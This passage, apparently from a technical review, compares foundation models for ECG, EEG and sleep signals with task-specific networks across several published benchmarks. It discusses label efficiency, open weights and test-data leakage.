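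|---|---|---|---|
| Low ejection fraction, Boston | I | 0.808 | 0.851 |
| Low ejection fraction, Boston | II | 0.808 | 0.831 |
| Heart rhythm, PTB-XL collection | I | 0.936 | 0.950 |
| Heart rhythm, PTB-XL collection | II | 0.933 | 0.923 |
| Arrhythmias, Chapman collection | I | 0.906 | 0.909 |
| Arrhythmias, Chapman collection | II | 0.909 | 0.876 |
| Heart rhythm, Icentia11K wearable recordings | Single | 0.933 | 0.972 |

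ECGFounder did better on lead I, which its developers had used to train its single-lead version. CLEF's performance held up on lead II, where it beat ECGFounder on most tests. When Shu's team pretrained CLEF on lead I alone, the two models performed about equally on that lead. CLEF thus came close to a model trained on more than a million patients with expert labels, while using fewer patients and no ECG labels. Both models were barely better than chance at predicting sudden cardiac death.

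Shu and colleagues could not get access to the Harvard-Emory recordings, but they could download ECGFounder and run it. They have published CLEF's code and weights, so ECGFounder's developers can also download and run CLEF. CLEF has not yet been tested on recordings from a real smartwatch. Even the wearable recordings came from gel electrodes on the chest, which give a cleaner signal than a finger on a watch.

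### Sleep: open weights, then a larger private dataset

A sleep laboratory records a patient's brain waves, eye movements, heartbeat, muscle activity and breathing overnight. Technicians label each stretch as wakefulness or a stage of sleep. Stanford's SleepFM learns from all these signals together. Thapa, He and colleagues trained the first version on over 100,000 hours of recordings from more than 14,000 people (*SleepFM*). Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues trained the next on over 585,000 hours (*A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, 2026). Anyone can download SleepFM's weights for non-commercial use, including through Braindecode's *SleepFMStager*, a version packaged for labelling sleep stages.

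SleepFM-2 followed in September 2026. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (Thapa, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining the model on 235,865 recordings. Most came from BioSerenity, a French company that does not allow the team to share them. The paper links to public code, but its availability statement doesn't mention weights.

The SleepFM-2 team tested whether one night's recording could predict 939 medical conditions over the next six years. They used the C-index, a measure similar to AUROC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to whichever of two people falls ill sooner. For 188 conditions, SleepFM-2 reached at least 0.75 in both Stanford patients and a Harvard group not used in pretraining. Age, sex and body mass index account for much of this performance. Across all 939 conditions, they alone gave an average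 of 0.683 at Stanford and 0.665 at Harvard, which SleepFM-2 raised modestly to 0.721 and 0.706. The team trained a new prediction layer on Harvard patients, so the Harvard results test the encoder rather than a finished predictor.

Outsiders could repeat much of this test if they had the weights, since data from both patient groups are available under credentialed access. *Stanford Sleep Bench* (2025) also uses the Stanford recordings and promised to release weights for several pretraining methods. *OSF* (2026) is a fully public alternative, pretrained on 166,500 hours of recordings from nine public sources and released in February 2026.

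About 100,000 volunteers in UK Biobank wore a movement sensor on the wrist for a week, and approved researchers can link those recordings to later diagnoses. Thapa and colleagues converted the movement data into rough breathing and heart signals that SleepFM-2 could process, then used the same test participants, outcomes and scoring program as an earlier study of models built specifically for the wrist sensor. The average C-index was 0.687 for SleepFM-2 and 0.688 for the specialised models. Some researchers worked on both studies. But unlike Apple's study, the SleepFM-2 study used a common test that other approved groups can run on the same people to check the result.

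Independent testing has been less favourable to sleep foundation models. In *On Sleep-Wake Disorder Identification from Polysomnographic Representations*, Dei Rossi, Fiorillo and colleagues (2026) compared self-supervised models with encoders trained on technicians' sleep-stage labels. They froze all the encoders and used them to identify six groups of sleep disorders in 7,906 recordings from a patient registry that none of the models had been trained on. The encoders trained on labels did better overall and needed less data for the new task. Sleep laboratories label stages routinely, so it may be a mistake to ignore the millions of labels already in their archives.

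### Brain waves: many public models and many tests

EEG is the clearest exception to the shortage of open signal models. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 30 publicly available foundation models in *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*. These include different sizes and versions of the same model, such as three of BIOT, so there are about 20 separate designs. The total of 30 is a minimum for what is publicly available, because the team selected models partly by how well known they were. SleepFM was among them and ranked well on some types of recording.

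Chen's team compared the 30 foundation models with 25 conventional ones on 57 tasks, including detecting seizures, labelling sleep stages and recognising which hand a person imagines moving. The foundation models did better on most tasks. The team also built HEAR, one of the top-ranked models, so other researchers should check its ranking, which they can do with the published test software. The team knew which datasets the models had trained on, so it could exclude scores from tests that overlapped with the training data.

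To isolate the effect of pretraining, Chen and colleagues trained ten of the designs from both pretrained and random weights. Pretraining improved the average result by 8.2% with all the labelled data, but by only 0.4% with 2% of the labels. This contradicts the usual argument that pretraining helps most when labels are scarce. They suggest that an EEG model needs a fair number of labelled examples before it can apply what it learned in pretraining. Many EEG datasets are also small, so 2% of one may be too little for either version to learn much.

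Results on other benchmarks are mixed. *EEG-Bench* (Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues, 2025) covers only diagnosis, with 11 tasks that include epilepsy, schizophrenia and Parkinson's disease. Simpler models often performed as well as foundation models, particularly when the test patients or recording conditions differed from those in training. *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), with 58 tasks, reports that EEG foundation models benefit greatly from fine-tuning but are of limited use when frozen. A clinic therefore can't count on good results from downloading one and training only a single simple layer on top.

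Benchmark results conflict on whether larger models perform better. In *OmniEEG-Bench*, larger models tended to rank higher, but Chen's team found no consistent pattern, and the 69-million-parameter version of REVE beat the 408-million version. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because the models also differ in training data and design. There is stronger evidence that more pretraining data helps. Chen's team kept one design fixed and increased its pretraining data from 600 to 30,000 hours. Its average score rose by 6.7 percentage points when training and test data came from the same people and by 4.2 points when they came from different people.

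Chen's team lists 11 earlier EEG benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, and their results differ. Open weights help here because a hospital can see where the models fail and rerun the test closest to its own patients.

### The owner matters more than the signal

Researchers have released about 20 EEG model designs, even though EEG recordings are as noisy as those from a watch, differ more between laboratories and can reveal private information. These properties therefore cannot be the general reason that open weights are scarce. Company ownership alone does not explain the shortage either, since Nokia published the weights of CLEF, which it trained on hospital data that anyone can download. Open weights are scarcest where a company collected the recordings itself and also sells products that could use the model. It has not been shown that Apple's and Google's reasons are commercial, but both companies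 have more to lose from sharing than a university does.

Participants' consent may also explain why the data are withheld. My Heart Counts let people choose whether to share their records only with Stanford or with qualified researchers worldwide. Of the 16,993 people in the full dataset, the team may share the records of 11,894, or 70%. Google's participants agreed to let their data be used for research and for developing health products, which does not necessarily include giving the recordings to others. But weights can be released while the recordings stay private, as several of the hospital ECG models show.

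EEG and sleep research could still become less open. If more pretraining data keeps improving the models, whoever holds the largest archive will have an advantage, and the largest archives may be private. SleepFM-2 already depends on a private archive. Public collections such as OpenMHC reduce that advantage, but they would need many more people to share data for months or years to match what a watch company receives every day.

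## The Oldenburg benchmark: do ECG foundation models beat task-specific ones?

Benchmarks of brain-wave models disagree about whether foundation models beat simpler networks. For ECGs, the most detailed test is *Benchmarking ECG FMs* by Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025), from the University of Oldenburg in Germany. It compared eight foundation models on 26 tasks from 12 public datasets. The tasks cover 1,650 targets, from atrial fibrillation to a patient's height. The best foundation models beat a good task-specific network on many tasks, usually by a small margin, but most of the eight did not beat it consistently.

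### Only models with public weights could take part

The team could not repeat other groups' pretraining, so it included only models with downloadable weights. Seven came from other developers, and the team built the eighth, ECG-CPC. The table uses the benchmark paper's figures, but the ECG counts for ECGFounder and ECG-FM include recordings that their developers did not use for pretraining. Pretraining used about 7.5 million ECGs for ECGFounder and 700,000 for ECG-FM.

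| Model | Type of network | Parameters | Pretraining ECGs | Pretraining task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder | Convolutional | 34 million | 10.7 million | Predict labels from clinicians' readings |
| ECG-JEPA | Transformer | 87 million | 174,000 | Predict an encoder's output for hidden parts |
| ST-MEM | Transformer | 90 million | 174,000 | Fill in hidden signal |
| MERL | Convolutional | 5 million | 800,000 | Match ECGs with written reports |
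| ECGFM-KED | Convolutional | 10 million | 800,000 | Match ECGs with written reports |
| HuBERT-ECG | Transformer | 97 million | 9.1 million | Identify hidden parts |
| ECG-FM | Transformer | 94 million | 1.5 million | Identify hidden parts and match neighbouring segments |
| ECG-CPC | State-space | 4 million | 10.7 million | Tell the true continuation of a signal from false ones |

Unreleased weights also limited a smaller comparison at the University of Münster. In *End-to-End Platform for Electrocardiogram Analysis and Model Fine-Tuning*, Bickmann, Plagwitz and colleagues (2026) used the second-best model from the 2021 PhysioNet Challenge because the winners had not provided weights. They also report that the owners of another ECG model declined a request to publish it, citing intellectual property and legal concerns. These cases are direct evidence that closed weights restrict outside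 checking, but they don't show how the missing models would have ranked.

### Why the choice of baseline matters

The main task-specific opponent in Oldenburg was S4, a compact network for long sequences. An S4 layer moves through the signal one time step at a time and carries a short list of numbers, called the state, from each step to the next. In simplified form:

new state = A × old state + B × new measurement

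output = C × new state

Training sets the values of A, B and C. A heartbeat from two seconds ago still affects the output if A preserves most of the old state, but its effect fades if A shrinks that state quickly. A transformer instead compares every time step with every other, which takes more computation.

The Oldenburg version has four of these layers and 2.2 million parameters, about a fortieth as many as ECG-FM. Its training starts from random weights, and it processes 2.5 seconds of signal at a time, or 250 measurements per lead. For a ten-second ECG, the team averaged its predictions for four consecutive segments.

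The foundation models would have looked better against a weaker baseline. The team also trained Net1D, the network design behind ECGFounder, from random weights. On EchoNext, a dataset that pairs ECGs with findings from heart ultrasound, Net1D reached an average AUROC of 0.803 and S4 reached 0.819. Six of the eight foundation models beat Net1D, but only two beat S4, and only ECG-CPC's lead over S4 was statistically significant. Al-Masud and colleagues criticise several developers, including those of ECGFounder and ECG-JEPA, for comparing their models with weak baselines.

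How S4 compares with earlier published results is less clear than the team suggests. For cardiac diagnoses at discharge, the paper's text reports an AUROC of 0.908 for S4, well above an earlier published score of 0.843, but the main results table lists 0.780. Several other hospital tasks have similar discrepancies, perhaps because the figures average different sets of labels. The team's claim that S4 matches or beats published results is therefore best supported on PTB-XL, a German ECG collection, where S4 scored 0.941 and an earlier study reported 0.942. Comparisons within the results table do not depend on those older scores.

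### Results by type of task

To rank the ten networks, the team resampled each test set 1,000 times and gave networks the same rank when it found no significant difference between them. The table shows each network's median rank by task group after fine-tuning, where 1 is best.

| Task group | Source of test data | ECG-CPC | ECG-JEPA | ECGFounder | ECG-FM | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading adults' ECGs | Nine collections | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
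| Reading children's ECGs | One collection | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Heart structure and function | EchoNext | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Cardiac discharge diagnoses | Boston | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Other discharge diagnoses | Boston | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Acute-care predictions | Boston | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patient characteristics | Boston | 1 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |

ECG-CPC, ECG-JEPA and ECGFounder did best on adult ECG reading, and often beat S4 significantly. ECG-CPC ranked above S4 on five of the 11 adult tasks for which the team trained models, and below it on none. The gains were larger on some of the smaller datasets. On CPSC-Extra, which has 3,441 usable ECGs, S4 scored 0.852 and the three foundation models 0.897 to 0.906. On the Brazilian CODE-15% collection, which has about 345,000, S4 scored 0.990 and the three foundation models 0.987 to 0.991. Dataset size may not be the only reason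 for the difference, because CODE-15% has only six labels, all fairly easy.

For acute care, the models predicted death, admission to intensive care and deterioration, such as cardiac arrest, from a patient's first emergency ECG. The team writes that no foundation model significantly beat S4 here, but its own task-by-task ranking puts ECG-CPC, ECG-FM and ECGFounder above S4 only on intensive-care admission. Their AUROCs were between 0.748 and 0.753, while S4 scored 0.745, a difference that would rarely matter to a hospital.

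The team describes ECG-CPC as dominating five of the seven groups, all outside ordinary ECG reading. By median rank, it was alone in first place in only two of them, heart structure and patient characteristics. It tied with S4 on cardiac diagnoses and with ECG-FM on other diagnoses, and six networks shared first place on acute care. Four of the five groups also come from the same Boston collection, MIMIC-IV-ECG, so their results don't independently confirm each other. Discharge diagnoses from that hospital make up about two-thirds of the benchmark's 1,650 targets.

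ECG-FM may have had an advantage on the Boston tasks because its developers had pretrained it on recordings from the same collection. It was one of the best models on those tasks and estimated patients' ages most accurately, with an average error of 7.8 years compared with 8.7 for S4, but it came last on EchoNext. Pretraining on the Boston collection is not enough by itself, however, since HuBERT-ECG's pretraining also included it and that model came last or tied for last in all four Boston groups. ECG-CPC's pretraining did not include the Boston collection.

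The EchoNext result also weakens ECG-FM's best evidence. In its developers' tests on Toronto patients, ECG-FM outperformed task-specific networks at detecting a low ejection fraction. That advantage did not carry over to EchoNext, where ECG-FM detected an ejection fraction of 45% or less with an AUROC of 0.873, the lowest of all ten networks, compared with 0.897 for S4 and 0.910 for ECG-CPC. The two tests used different patients, cut-offs and comparison networks, so the EchoNext result doesn't disprove the Toronto one.

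Fine-tuning settings may explain part of ECG-FM's poor result. The Oldenburg team updated the early layers of each network more slowly than the later ones, which protects what they learned in pretraining. When the team used the same learning rate for every layer of ECG-FM, its AUROC on EchoNext fell from 0.772 to 0.499, no better than guessing. ECGFounder scored almost the same either way. A group that knows ECG-FM well might therefore get better results from it, while ECGFounder is easier to fine-tune well without that experience.

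The benchmark also leaves out external validation. The team trained and tested every model on separate parts of the same datasets, so the rankings apply to a hospital that trains a model on its own patients' data. They may change when a hospital uses a model that another hospital has fine-tuned.

### Results with frozen encoders

In a second test, the team froze each foundation model's encoder and trained only a small layer that learned which moments in the recording to weight most heavily. They still trained all of S4's weights, which made the comparison demanding for the foundation models. ECGFounder and ECG-JEPA matched S4 on adult ECG reading. A hospital could therefore use either as a fixed encoder for ordinary diagnoses and train only a small layer for each new diagnosis.

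Elsewhere, freezing usually reduced performance too much. ECG-CPC was still the best foundation model in most groups, but S4 generally matched or beat it. ECG-FM fell from third to eighth on adult ECGs, and its score on PTB-XL's full set of labels dropped from 0.927 to 0.884.

Results also depended on the layer the team added. On the same PTB-XL task, ECG-CPC scored 0.904 with a simple linear probe and 0.931 with the layer that weighted different moments. The team suggests that ECG-CPC's pretraining taught it to describe individual moments but not to summarise a whole recording. Anyone using a linear probe to choose an encoder could therefore reject one that would do very well after fine-tuning.

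### How many labels pretraining saves

To measure label efficiency, the Oldenburg team trained S4 and its three best foundation models on shrinking portions of EchoNext, down to 1/128 of the data. It then fitted a curve to each model's results:

error = C × N^(−α) + L₀

Here, error is 1 minus AUROC, and N is the number of labelled ECGs. C sets the height of the curve, α sets how quickly the error falls, and L₀ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The label-efficiency ratio compares two of these curves:

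r = N* / N

N is the number of labelled ECGs used to train S4, and N* is the number the foundation model needs to reach the same score. A ratio N*/N of 0.11 means that the foundation model needs 110 labelled ECGs to match S4 trained on 1,000, a ninefold reduction.

The paper's ninefold figure actually applies to a much smaller dataset. With 250 labelled ECGs, S4's fitted error is:

0.677 × 250^(−0.206) + 0.089 = 0.306

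ECG-JEPA's curve has almost no remaining error, so its formula is 0.402 × N^(−0.083). It reaches 0.306 at about 27 ECGs, compared with S4's 250, a ratio of 0.11. When S4 has 1,000 labels, the ratio is 0.27, so ECG-JEPA would need about 270. The table gives the ratios for all three models, with the saving in brackets.

| Labelled ECGs used by S4 | ECGFounder | ECG-JEPA | ECG-CPC |
|---|---|---|---|
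| 250 | 0.30 (3.3 times) | 0.11 (9.1 times) | 0.21 (4.8 times) |
| 500 | 0.40 (2.5 times) | 0.17 (5.9 times) | 0.27 (3.7 times) |
| 1,000 | 0.51 (2.0 times) | 0.27 (3.7 times) | 0.34 (2.9 times) |
| 2,000 | 0.62 (1.6 times) | 0.40 (2.5 times) | 0.40 (2.5 times) |

The paper's headline claim that foundation models improve label efficiency by 3.3 to 9 times is based only on the top row. At 2,000 labels, the improvement is 1.6 to 2.5 times. The accompanying text is confusing because its ranges for 250 to 1,000 labels include values close to those for 2,000.

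The top row is also the least certain. EchoNext contributes 82,543 ECGs to the benchmark, so the smallest training set, at 1/128, probably had a little under 645, because the team also had to set aside test patients. The figures for 250 labels, and especially for 27, therefore come from extending the curves below the sizes the team tested. The numbers being compared all fall within the tested range only at 2,000 labels, so the best-supported estimate is a roughly twofold reduction in labels.

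The same curves also help isolate the effect of pretraining. At 2,000 labels, ECG-CPC's AUROC was about 0.790 with pretraining and 0.768 from random weights, while ECGFounder's was about 0.780 and 0.766. Pretraining helped both networks, and without it both scored below S4, which reached 0.770. With the full dataset, only ECG-CPC was still significantly ahead of S4.

These estimates cover one dataset and the three strongest foundation models. The weaker ones might save fewer labels or none at all.

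### Does size matter?

Al-Masud and colleagues conclude that a network's design matters more than its size. ECG-CPC has about a ninth as many parameters as ECGFounder, and both were trained on the Harvard-Emory database. HuBERT-ECG, the largest model in the benchmark, was trained on 9.1 million ECGs but usually ranked near the bottom. The team also found that ten consecutive layers of ECG-JEPA produced nearly identical outputs, which suggests that some of its capacity goes unused.

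The results show that a small model can do well, but not why. ECG-CPC and ECGFounder differ in their pretraining tasks as well as their designs, and most of the other models learned from different data. The team acknowledges that separating these effects would require retraining all the designs on the same data. Newer state-space networks are also not necessarily better than S4. Two versions of Mamba, a later design, scored 0.895 and 0.914 on PTB-XL when trained from scratch, well below S4's 0.941.

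The team had an interest in the outcome because it built ECG-CPC and one member, Nils Strodthoff, had already worked on S4 for ECGs. It published its code and weights, so others can check the ranking. Pretraining ECG-CPC took three weeks on a single graphics processor, so a modestly funded group with access to the data could repeat the pretraining too.

### The Montreal results with very few labels

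The Montreal Heart Institute tested DeepECG-SSL on smaller datasets than Oldenburg used. On 127 ECGs, DeepECG-SSL distinguished two genetic types of long QT syndrome better than the team's supervised model did (0.931 against 0.850). Because the supervised model had also learned from a large ECG collection, this result does not measure the benefit of pretraining itself.

In a more relevant test on the same long QT task, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues found that pretrained models reached an AUROC of 0.875 (confidence interval 0.849 to 0.906), while models trained from random weights reached only 0.602 (0.533 to 0.672). This is the best evidence here that pretraining can make a very small dataset usable, though the patients all came from one institute.

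The benefit disappeared when labels were plentiful. For a moderately low ejection fraction, with about 538,000 labelled ECGs, the models trained from scratch scored 0.909 and 0.839. The smaller network, which has 1.5 million parameters compared with 90 million for DeepECG-SSL, did better, as S4 had against larger models in the Oldenburg benchmark.

The team also varied the amount of labelled data for ordinary ECG reading. DeepECG-SSL and the supervised model performed equally well when trained on at least 10% of the training set. With 1%, or about 10,000 ECGs, DeepECG-SSL's AUROC was 0.09 higher. Even 10,000 ECGs would have included very few examples of some of the 77 findings the models had to learn.

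Finding a good small network can take a lot of work. The Montreal team chose its supervised design after 670 training runs, and each family of networks took two weeks on a graphics processor. A hospital can avoid that search by starting with a published design such as S4.

### Emory: a favourable result against weak opponents

Foundation models appear to win more clearly in a benchmark led by Emory University in Atlanta. *An Electrocardiogram Multi-task Benchmark with Comprehensive Evaluations and Insightful Findings* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on five tasks using the Boston ECGs: measuring the time between heartbeats, estimating age, identifying sex, detecting abnormal potassium and classifying heart rhythms. The team ran each task without fine-tuning, with a few examples and with full fine-tuning, for a total of 15 comparisons.

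ECG-FM and two general foundation models for time series, MOMENT and TEMPO, won 12 of the 15. After full fine-tuning, MOMENT won three tasks and TEMPO two. ECG-FM won none, even though its pretraining data included the Boston collection.

The 80% figure is weak evidence on whether foundation models beat good task-specific networks, because the conventional models in the comparison, TimesNet and DLinear, performed so badly. After fine-tuning, TimesNet's estimates of patients' ages were off by 24.9 years on average. In Oldenburg's test on emergency patients from the same hospital, the simplest baseline was off by 15.1 years and S4 by 8.7. TimesNet also classified only 3% of heart rhythms correctly, worse than random guessing among 15 classes.

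Some of the winning scores are no better than a model would get by giving every patient the same answer. On the potassium task, the three foundation models had F1 scores of 0.49 or 0.50 after fine-tuning. About 97% of patients had normal potassium, so a model that called everyone normal would get an F1 of 0.985 for the normal group and 0 for the abnormal group, an average of 0.49. If Xu and colleagues averaged F1 in this way, as the scores suggest, the models had learned almost nothing useful about potassium.

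ECG-FM's fine-tuning probably failed on at least one other task. Its F1 for identifying sex was 0.34, close to the 0.33 a model would get by giving everyone the same answer. In the Oldenburg benchmark, it identified sex with an AUROC of 0.919. ECG-FM also failed to learn in that benchmark when the fine-tuning settings were unsuitable, which may explain the difference.

### Münster: small networks trained from scratch

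Results from the Münster study suggest the opposite. Bickmann and colleagues built ExChanGeAI, a free platform that lets clinicians train ECG models on their own computers without programming. To test it, they trained two small networks, InceptionTime and XceptionTime, on one-tenth of PTB-XL (fewer than 2,000 ECGs) and evaluated them on patients from China, Boston and Münster. For a separate task, predicting whether a patient needed a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, they used Münster patients for both training and testing.

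Across the nine tests outside PTB-XL, InceptionTime averaged an F1 of 0.567 and XceptionTime 0.562, compared with 0.359 for ECG-FM. These results appear to contradict the claim that pretraining helps most when labels are scarce.

But the comparison put ECG-FM at a disadvantage. The team trained every layer of the two small networks but only the final layer of ECG-FM, which left nearly all of its 90 million parameters unchanged. In the Oldenburg benchmark, ECG-FM was one of the models that depended most on full fine-tuning. The Münster result shows that a frozen ECG-FM can be a poor choice, but it doesn't show that a fully fine-tuned one would lose to the small networks.

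The small networks were also unreliable on new patients. XceptionTime's F1 for recognising blocked electrical pathways in the heart was 0.912 on PTB-XL and 0.827 in Münster, but only 0.101 on the Chinese data. Labels for the Boston tests and most of the Münster tests came from diagnosis codes, which may reflect information not visible in the ECG, so some of the errors may be in the labels.

One part of the study, the blood-flow task, supports pretraining. The team had 480 patients for this task and set aside 96 for testing. XceptionTime scored 0.688 when trained from scratch and 0.750 when first trained on ordinary diagnoses from most of PTB-XL. With only 96 test patients, the difference could be due to chance, but it agrees with the Montreal finding that earlier training on ECGs can help with a small new dataset.

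An earlier preprint of the paper, *ExChanGeAI* (Bickmann, Plagwitz and colleagues, 2025), included the team's own foundation model, CardX, pretrained on more than a million ECGs. CardX had an average F1 of 0.540. It beat ECG-FM and gave more consistent results than the small networks, but its average was lower than theirs. The journal version's main results table omits CardX.

The Münster team also had trouble running ECG-FM. It needed a custom library that worked only with an outdated version of Python, and the team could not convert the model to the platform's standard file format, so they had to test it with separate code. The team could do this because the weights were downloadable, but a clinician without programming skills could not have used them in the platform.

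### Clifford's doubt about pretraining

The Oldenburg benchmark partly supports Clifford's doubt that pretraining beats training directly on the target task, since S4 matched or beat most of the foundation models on most groups of tasks. But ECG-CPC beat S4 on heart structure and several adult ECG tasks, so that doubt does not fully apply to the best current models.

The studies that Clifford cites provide weaker evidence. Judging by their titles, only one of the six, *Transfer learning in ECG diagnosis* by Nguyen and Do (2025), is specifically about ECGs. In another, Raghu and colleagues (2019) found that pretraining medical-image networks on everyday photographs sped up learning but did not significantly improve final performance, and that smaller networks did about as well.

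ECGs from two hospitals are far more alike than a photograph and a medical scan, so pretraining on ECGs should transfer better. The Montreal long QT result suggests that it can. Raghu's finding about small networks is more relevant, because the Oldenburg and Montreal teams found much the same with ECGs. Clifford does not cite the Oldenburg benchmark, even though the benchmark tests the claim more directly than the photograph study does.

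### Choosing between the two approaches

For a disease with only a few hundred labelled ECGs, a hospital should start with a pretrained model. The evidence comes mainly from one rare disease in Montreal, but the gain there was large, and downloading a model takes little effort compared with finding more patients.

With a few thousand labels, pretraining is still likely to help, but less. If a hospital needed 2,000 ECGs with matching ultrasound results to train S4, by Oldenburg's estimate it would need about 800 with ECG-CPC or ECG-JEPA and 1,240 with ECGFounder. That could save hundreds of ultrasound scans if the hospital had to perform them just for training, but very little if it already had the results on file.

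If the hospital has tens of thousands of labels or more, a small task-specific network is competitive with a foundation model and may be the better choice. The hospital should train both and keep the foundation model only if it does better on local patients. ECG-CPC is the strongest candidate for predicting ultrasound findings or patient characteristics. For ordinary ECG reading, ECGFounder and ECG-JEPA are equally good, but ECGFounder is less sensitive to the fine-tuning settings.

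Speed is rarely the deciding factor when choosing a model for a hospital server. In Oldenburg's speed test, a single graphics processor handled 2,221 inputs a second with ECGFounder, 692 with ECG-FM, 442 with ECG-CPC and 99 with ECG-JEPA. Even the slowest rate would allow more than eight million inputs a day. Speed matters more on a portable ECG machine, and parameter count predicts it poorly, since ECG-CPC is far smaller than ECG-FM but ran more slowly.

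## BenchECG and the PhysioNet Challenges: what outsiders need in order to check a model

The Oldenburg team could rank eight ECG models because their developers had published the weights. But in the same month, September 2025, a team at the Medical University of Innsbruck published another benchmark with a different winner, and a third ranking in 2026 put yet another model first. To judge such results, an outsider needs to know, besides the weights, which recordings each model was trained on, which version the testers ran and how they tuned it. To check the method behind a model, an outsider also needs code that can retrain it.

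### How many models outsiders can run

Many pretrained ECG models lack the public code or weights that outsiders need to check them. For a 2026 comparison in npj Digital Medicine, researchers searched the literature in July 2025 for pretrained ECG models and accepted only those with public code and weights, among other criteria. They accepted 14 models and rejected 37. Thirty-one of the rejected models, about 60% of all 51, lacked public code, public weights or both.

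Most of the 31 also failed for other reasons, such as pretraining on fewer than 100,000 ECGs or never being tested on an outside dataset. Nine failed only because their code or weights were missing. Those nine include models pretrained on 6 million and 4.9 million ECGs, so the comparison left out some of the larger efforts in the field. At least four of the 31 had public code but no weights, so a tester would have had to repeat the pretraining.

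Pulse-signal models did no better. The researchers accepted three and rejected 20, and 16 of the rejected models lacked code or weights. The earlier sample of ten ECG models looked better, with seven downloadable, because it favoured models with download pages. Some developers may have released more code or weights since July 2025.

Missing code is an old problem in medical machine learning. In an earlier audit, McDermott and colleagues found that fewer than half of the health papers they surveyed provided code (cited in Shkolnikov, 2026, *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*). That audit counted papers of all kinds and the 2025 search counted pretrained models, so the two figures don't show whether sharing has improved.

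### Test recordings that a model has already seen

A public model can still get a misleading score if its pretraining data include the test data, a problem known as leakage. The Boston collection, MIMIC-IV-ECG, holds about 800,000 ECGs from 161,000 patients, or roughly five each. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on all of them, and an outsider then tests how well it estimates those patients' ages. The model was trained to fill in hidden stretches of the same recordings, so it has adapted to these patients and this hospital's machines, and it may do worse on new patients. Removing only the test recordings from pretraining would not fully solve the problem, because other ECGs from the same patients would remain.

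The leak is more serious for models trained on ECGs paired with written reports, since a report may contain the diagnosis the model is tested on.

The Innsbruck benchmark, described in *BenchECG and xECG* (Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues, 2025), excludes any model pretrained on one of the test datasets. Based on the pretraining data that Al-Masud and colleagues list, this rule excludes four of the eight models in the Oldenburg benchmark.

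| Model | BenchECG test datasets in its pretraining data | Eligible for BenchECG |
|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder | None | Yes |
| ECG-JEPA | None | Yes |
| ST-MEM | None | Yes |
| ECG-CPC | None | Yes |
| MERL | MIMIC-IV-ECG | No |
| ECGFM-KED | MIMIC-IV-ECG | No |
| ECG-FM | MIMIC-IV-ECG, PTB-XL, CPSC2018 | No |
| HuBERT-ECG | MIMIC-IV-ECG, PTB-XL, CPSC2018 | No |

Montreal's DeepECG-SSL and Nokia's CLEF would also be ineligible, since both learned from the Boston recordings.

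The rule against testing models on their pretraining data most affects models trained on public data, which are the easiest to rebuild. ECG-FM was pretrained only on public recordings, which benchmark builders also want for their tests. ECGFounder, which was trained on hospital records that require credentials, is eligible. Researchers could avoid this conflict by agreeing to reserve a few public collections for testing, but this would leave less data for pretraining.

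ECG-FM's published scores may still be correct despite its exclusion, because its developers set aside their own test recordings. But their split of the data may not match BenchECG's, and BenchECG tests age estimates on the entire Boston collection, so no unseen part would be left.

Lunelli and colleagues make one exception, for the Brazilian collection CODE-15%. BenchECG uses it only to train models for two tasks and tests them on patients from other countries, so earlier training on it gives a model no information about the test patients. The exception is also convenient, because ST-MEM and ECG-JEPA were trained on CODE-15%, and the Innsbruck team's own model was trained on the larger collection that contains it.

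Outsiders can apply such a rule only if developers say exactly what data they used. Even the BenchECG paper is unclear about this, listing about 2.37 million recordings for pretraining the team's model in its methods section but giving a total of about 8 million ECGs in its discussion. Anyone can download the Innsbruck model and rerun the benchmark, but retraining the model requires permission from the owners of its largest data source, the full CODE collection.

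### Ten tasks and one average

BenchECG has eight public datasets, seven for testing and one for training only. Together they contain about 1.67 million recordings, but 500,000 of these are short pulse recordings from 169 people, some of them artificially altered copies. The ten tasks go well beyond the standard hospital ECG. They include finding sleep apnoea (interrupted breathing) in overnight recordings, locating individual heartbeats during hard exercise, and detecting atrial fibrillation from a wearable's pulse signal.

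The team built its own model, xECG, with long recordings in mind. In a transformer, doubling the length of a recording quadruples the number of comparisons between its parts. An eight-hour overnight recording is 2,880 times as long as a ten-second one, so it would need about 8.3 million times as many comparisons. xECG uses an xLSTM, a recurrent network that updates a memory as it moves through the signal. Its computation grows only in proportion to length, so the overnight recording takes 2,880 times as much as the ten-second one.

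For pretraining, the team cut each patient's ECGs into long pieces of six to ten seconds and short ones of one to three. They trained one copy of the network, the student, to match the output of a second copy, the teacher, for a different long piece from the same patient. The teacher's weights are a slowly changing average of the student's. Both copies could meet this goal by giving the same output for every ECG, so the team added a loss term that rewards varied outputs.

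Lunelli's team fine-tuned each model five times per task and averaged the results. The table gives scores for seven tasks. The second column of scores is for xECG's network trained from random weights.

| Task | Measure | xECG | Same network, no pretraining | ST-MEM | ECG-JEPA | ECGFounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five broad diagnoses, PTB-XL | AUROC | 0.928 | 0.891 | 0.930 | 0.923 | 0.930 |
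| Nine ECG findings, CPSC2018 | AUROC | 0.981 | 0.951 | 0.958 | 0.965 | 0.969 |
| Atrial fibrillation from pulse | AUROC | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.643 | 0.818 | 0.846 |
| Sleep apnoea, overnight ECG | AUROC | 0.932 | 0.853 | 0.702 | 0.592 | 0.579 |
| Type of each heartbeat | F1 | 0.677 | 0.402 | 0.644 | 0.583 | 0.207 |
| Locating heartbeats, half-hour ECG | F1 | 0.921 | 0.889 | 0.937 | 0.909 | 0.011 |
| Locating heartbeats, exercise | F1 | 0.968 | 0.966 | 0.986 | 0.859 | 0.082 |

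xECG had the highest average score across all ten tasks, 0.868. On PTB-XL, the most familiar test, the fine-tuned foundation models scored within 0.008 of each other, too close to guide a hospital's choice. Scores differed far more on sleep apnoea, where xECG scored 0.932 and the next-best foundation model scored 0.702.

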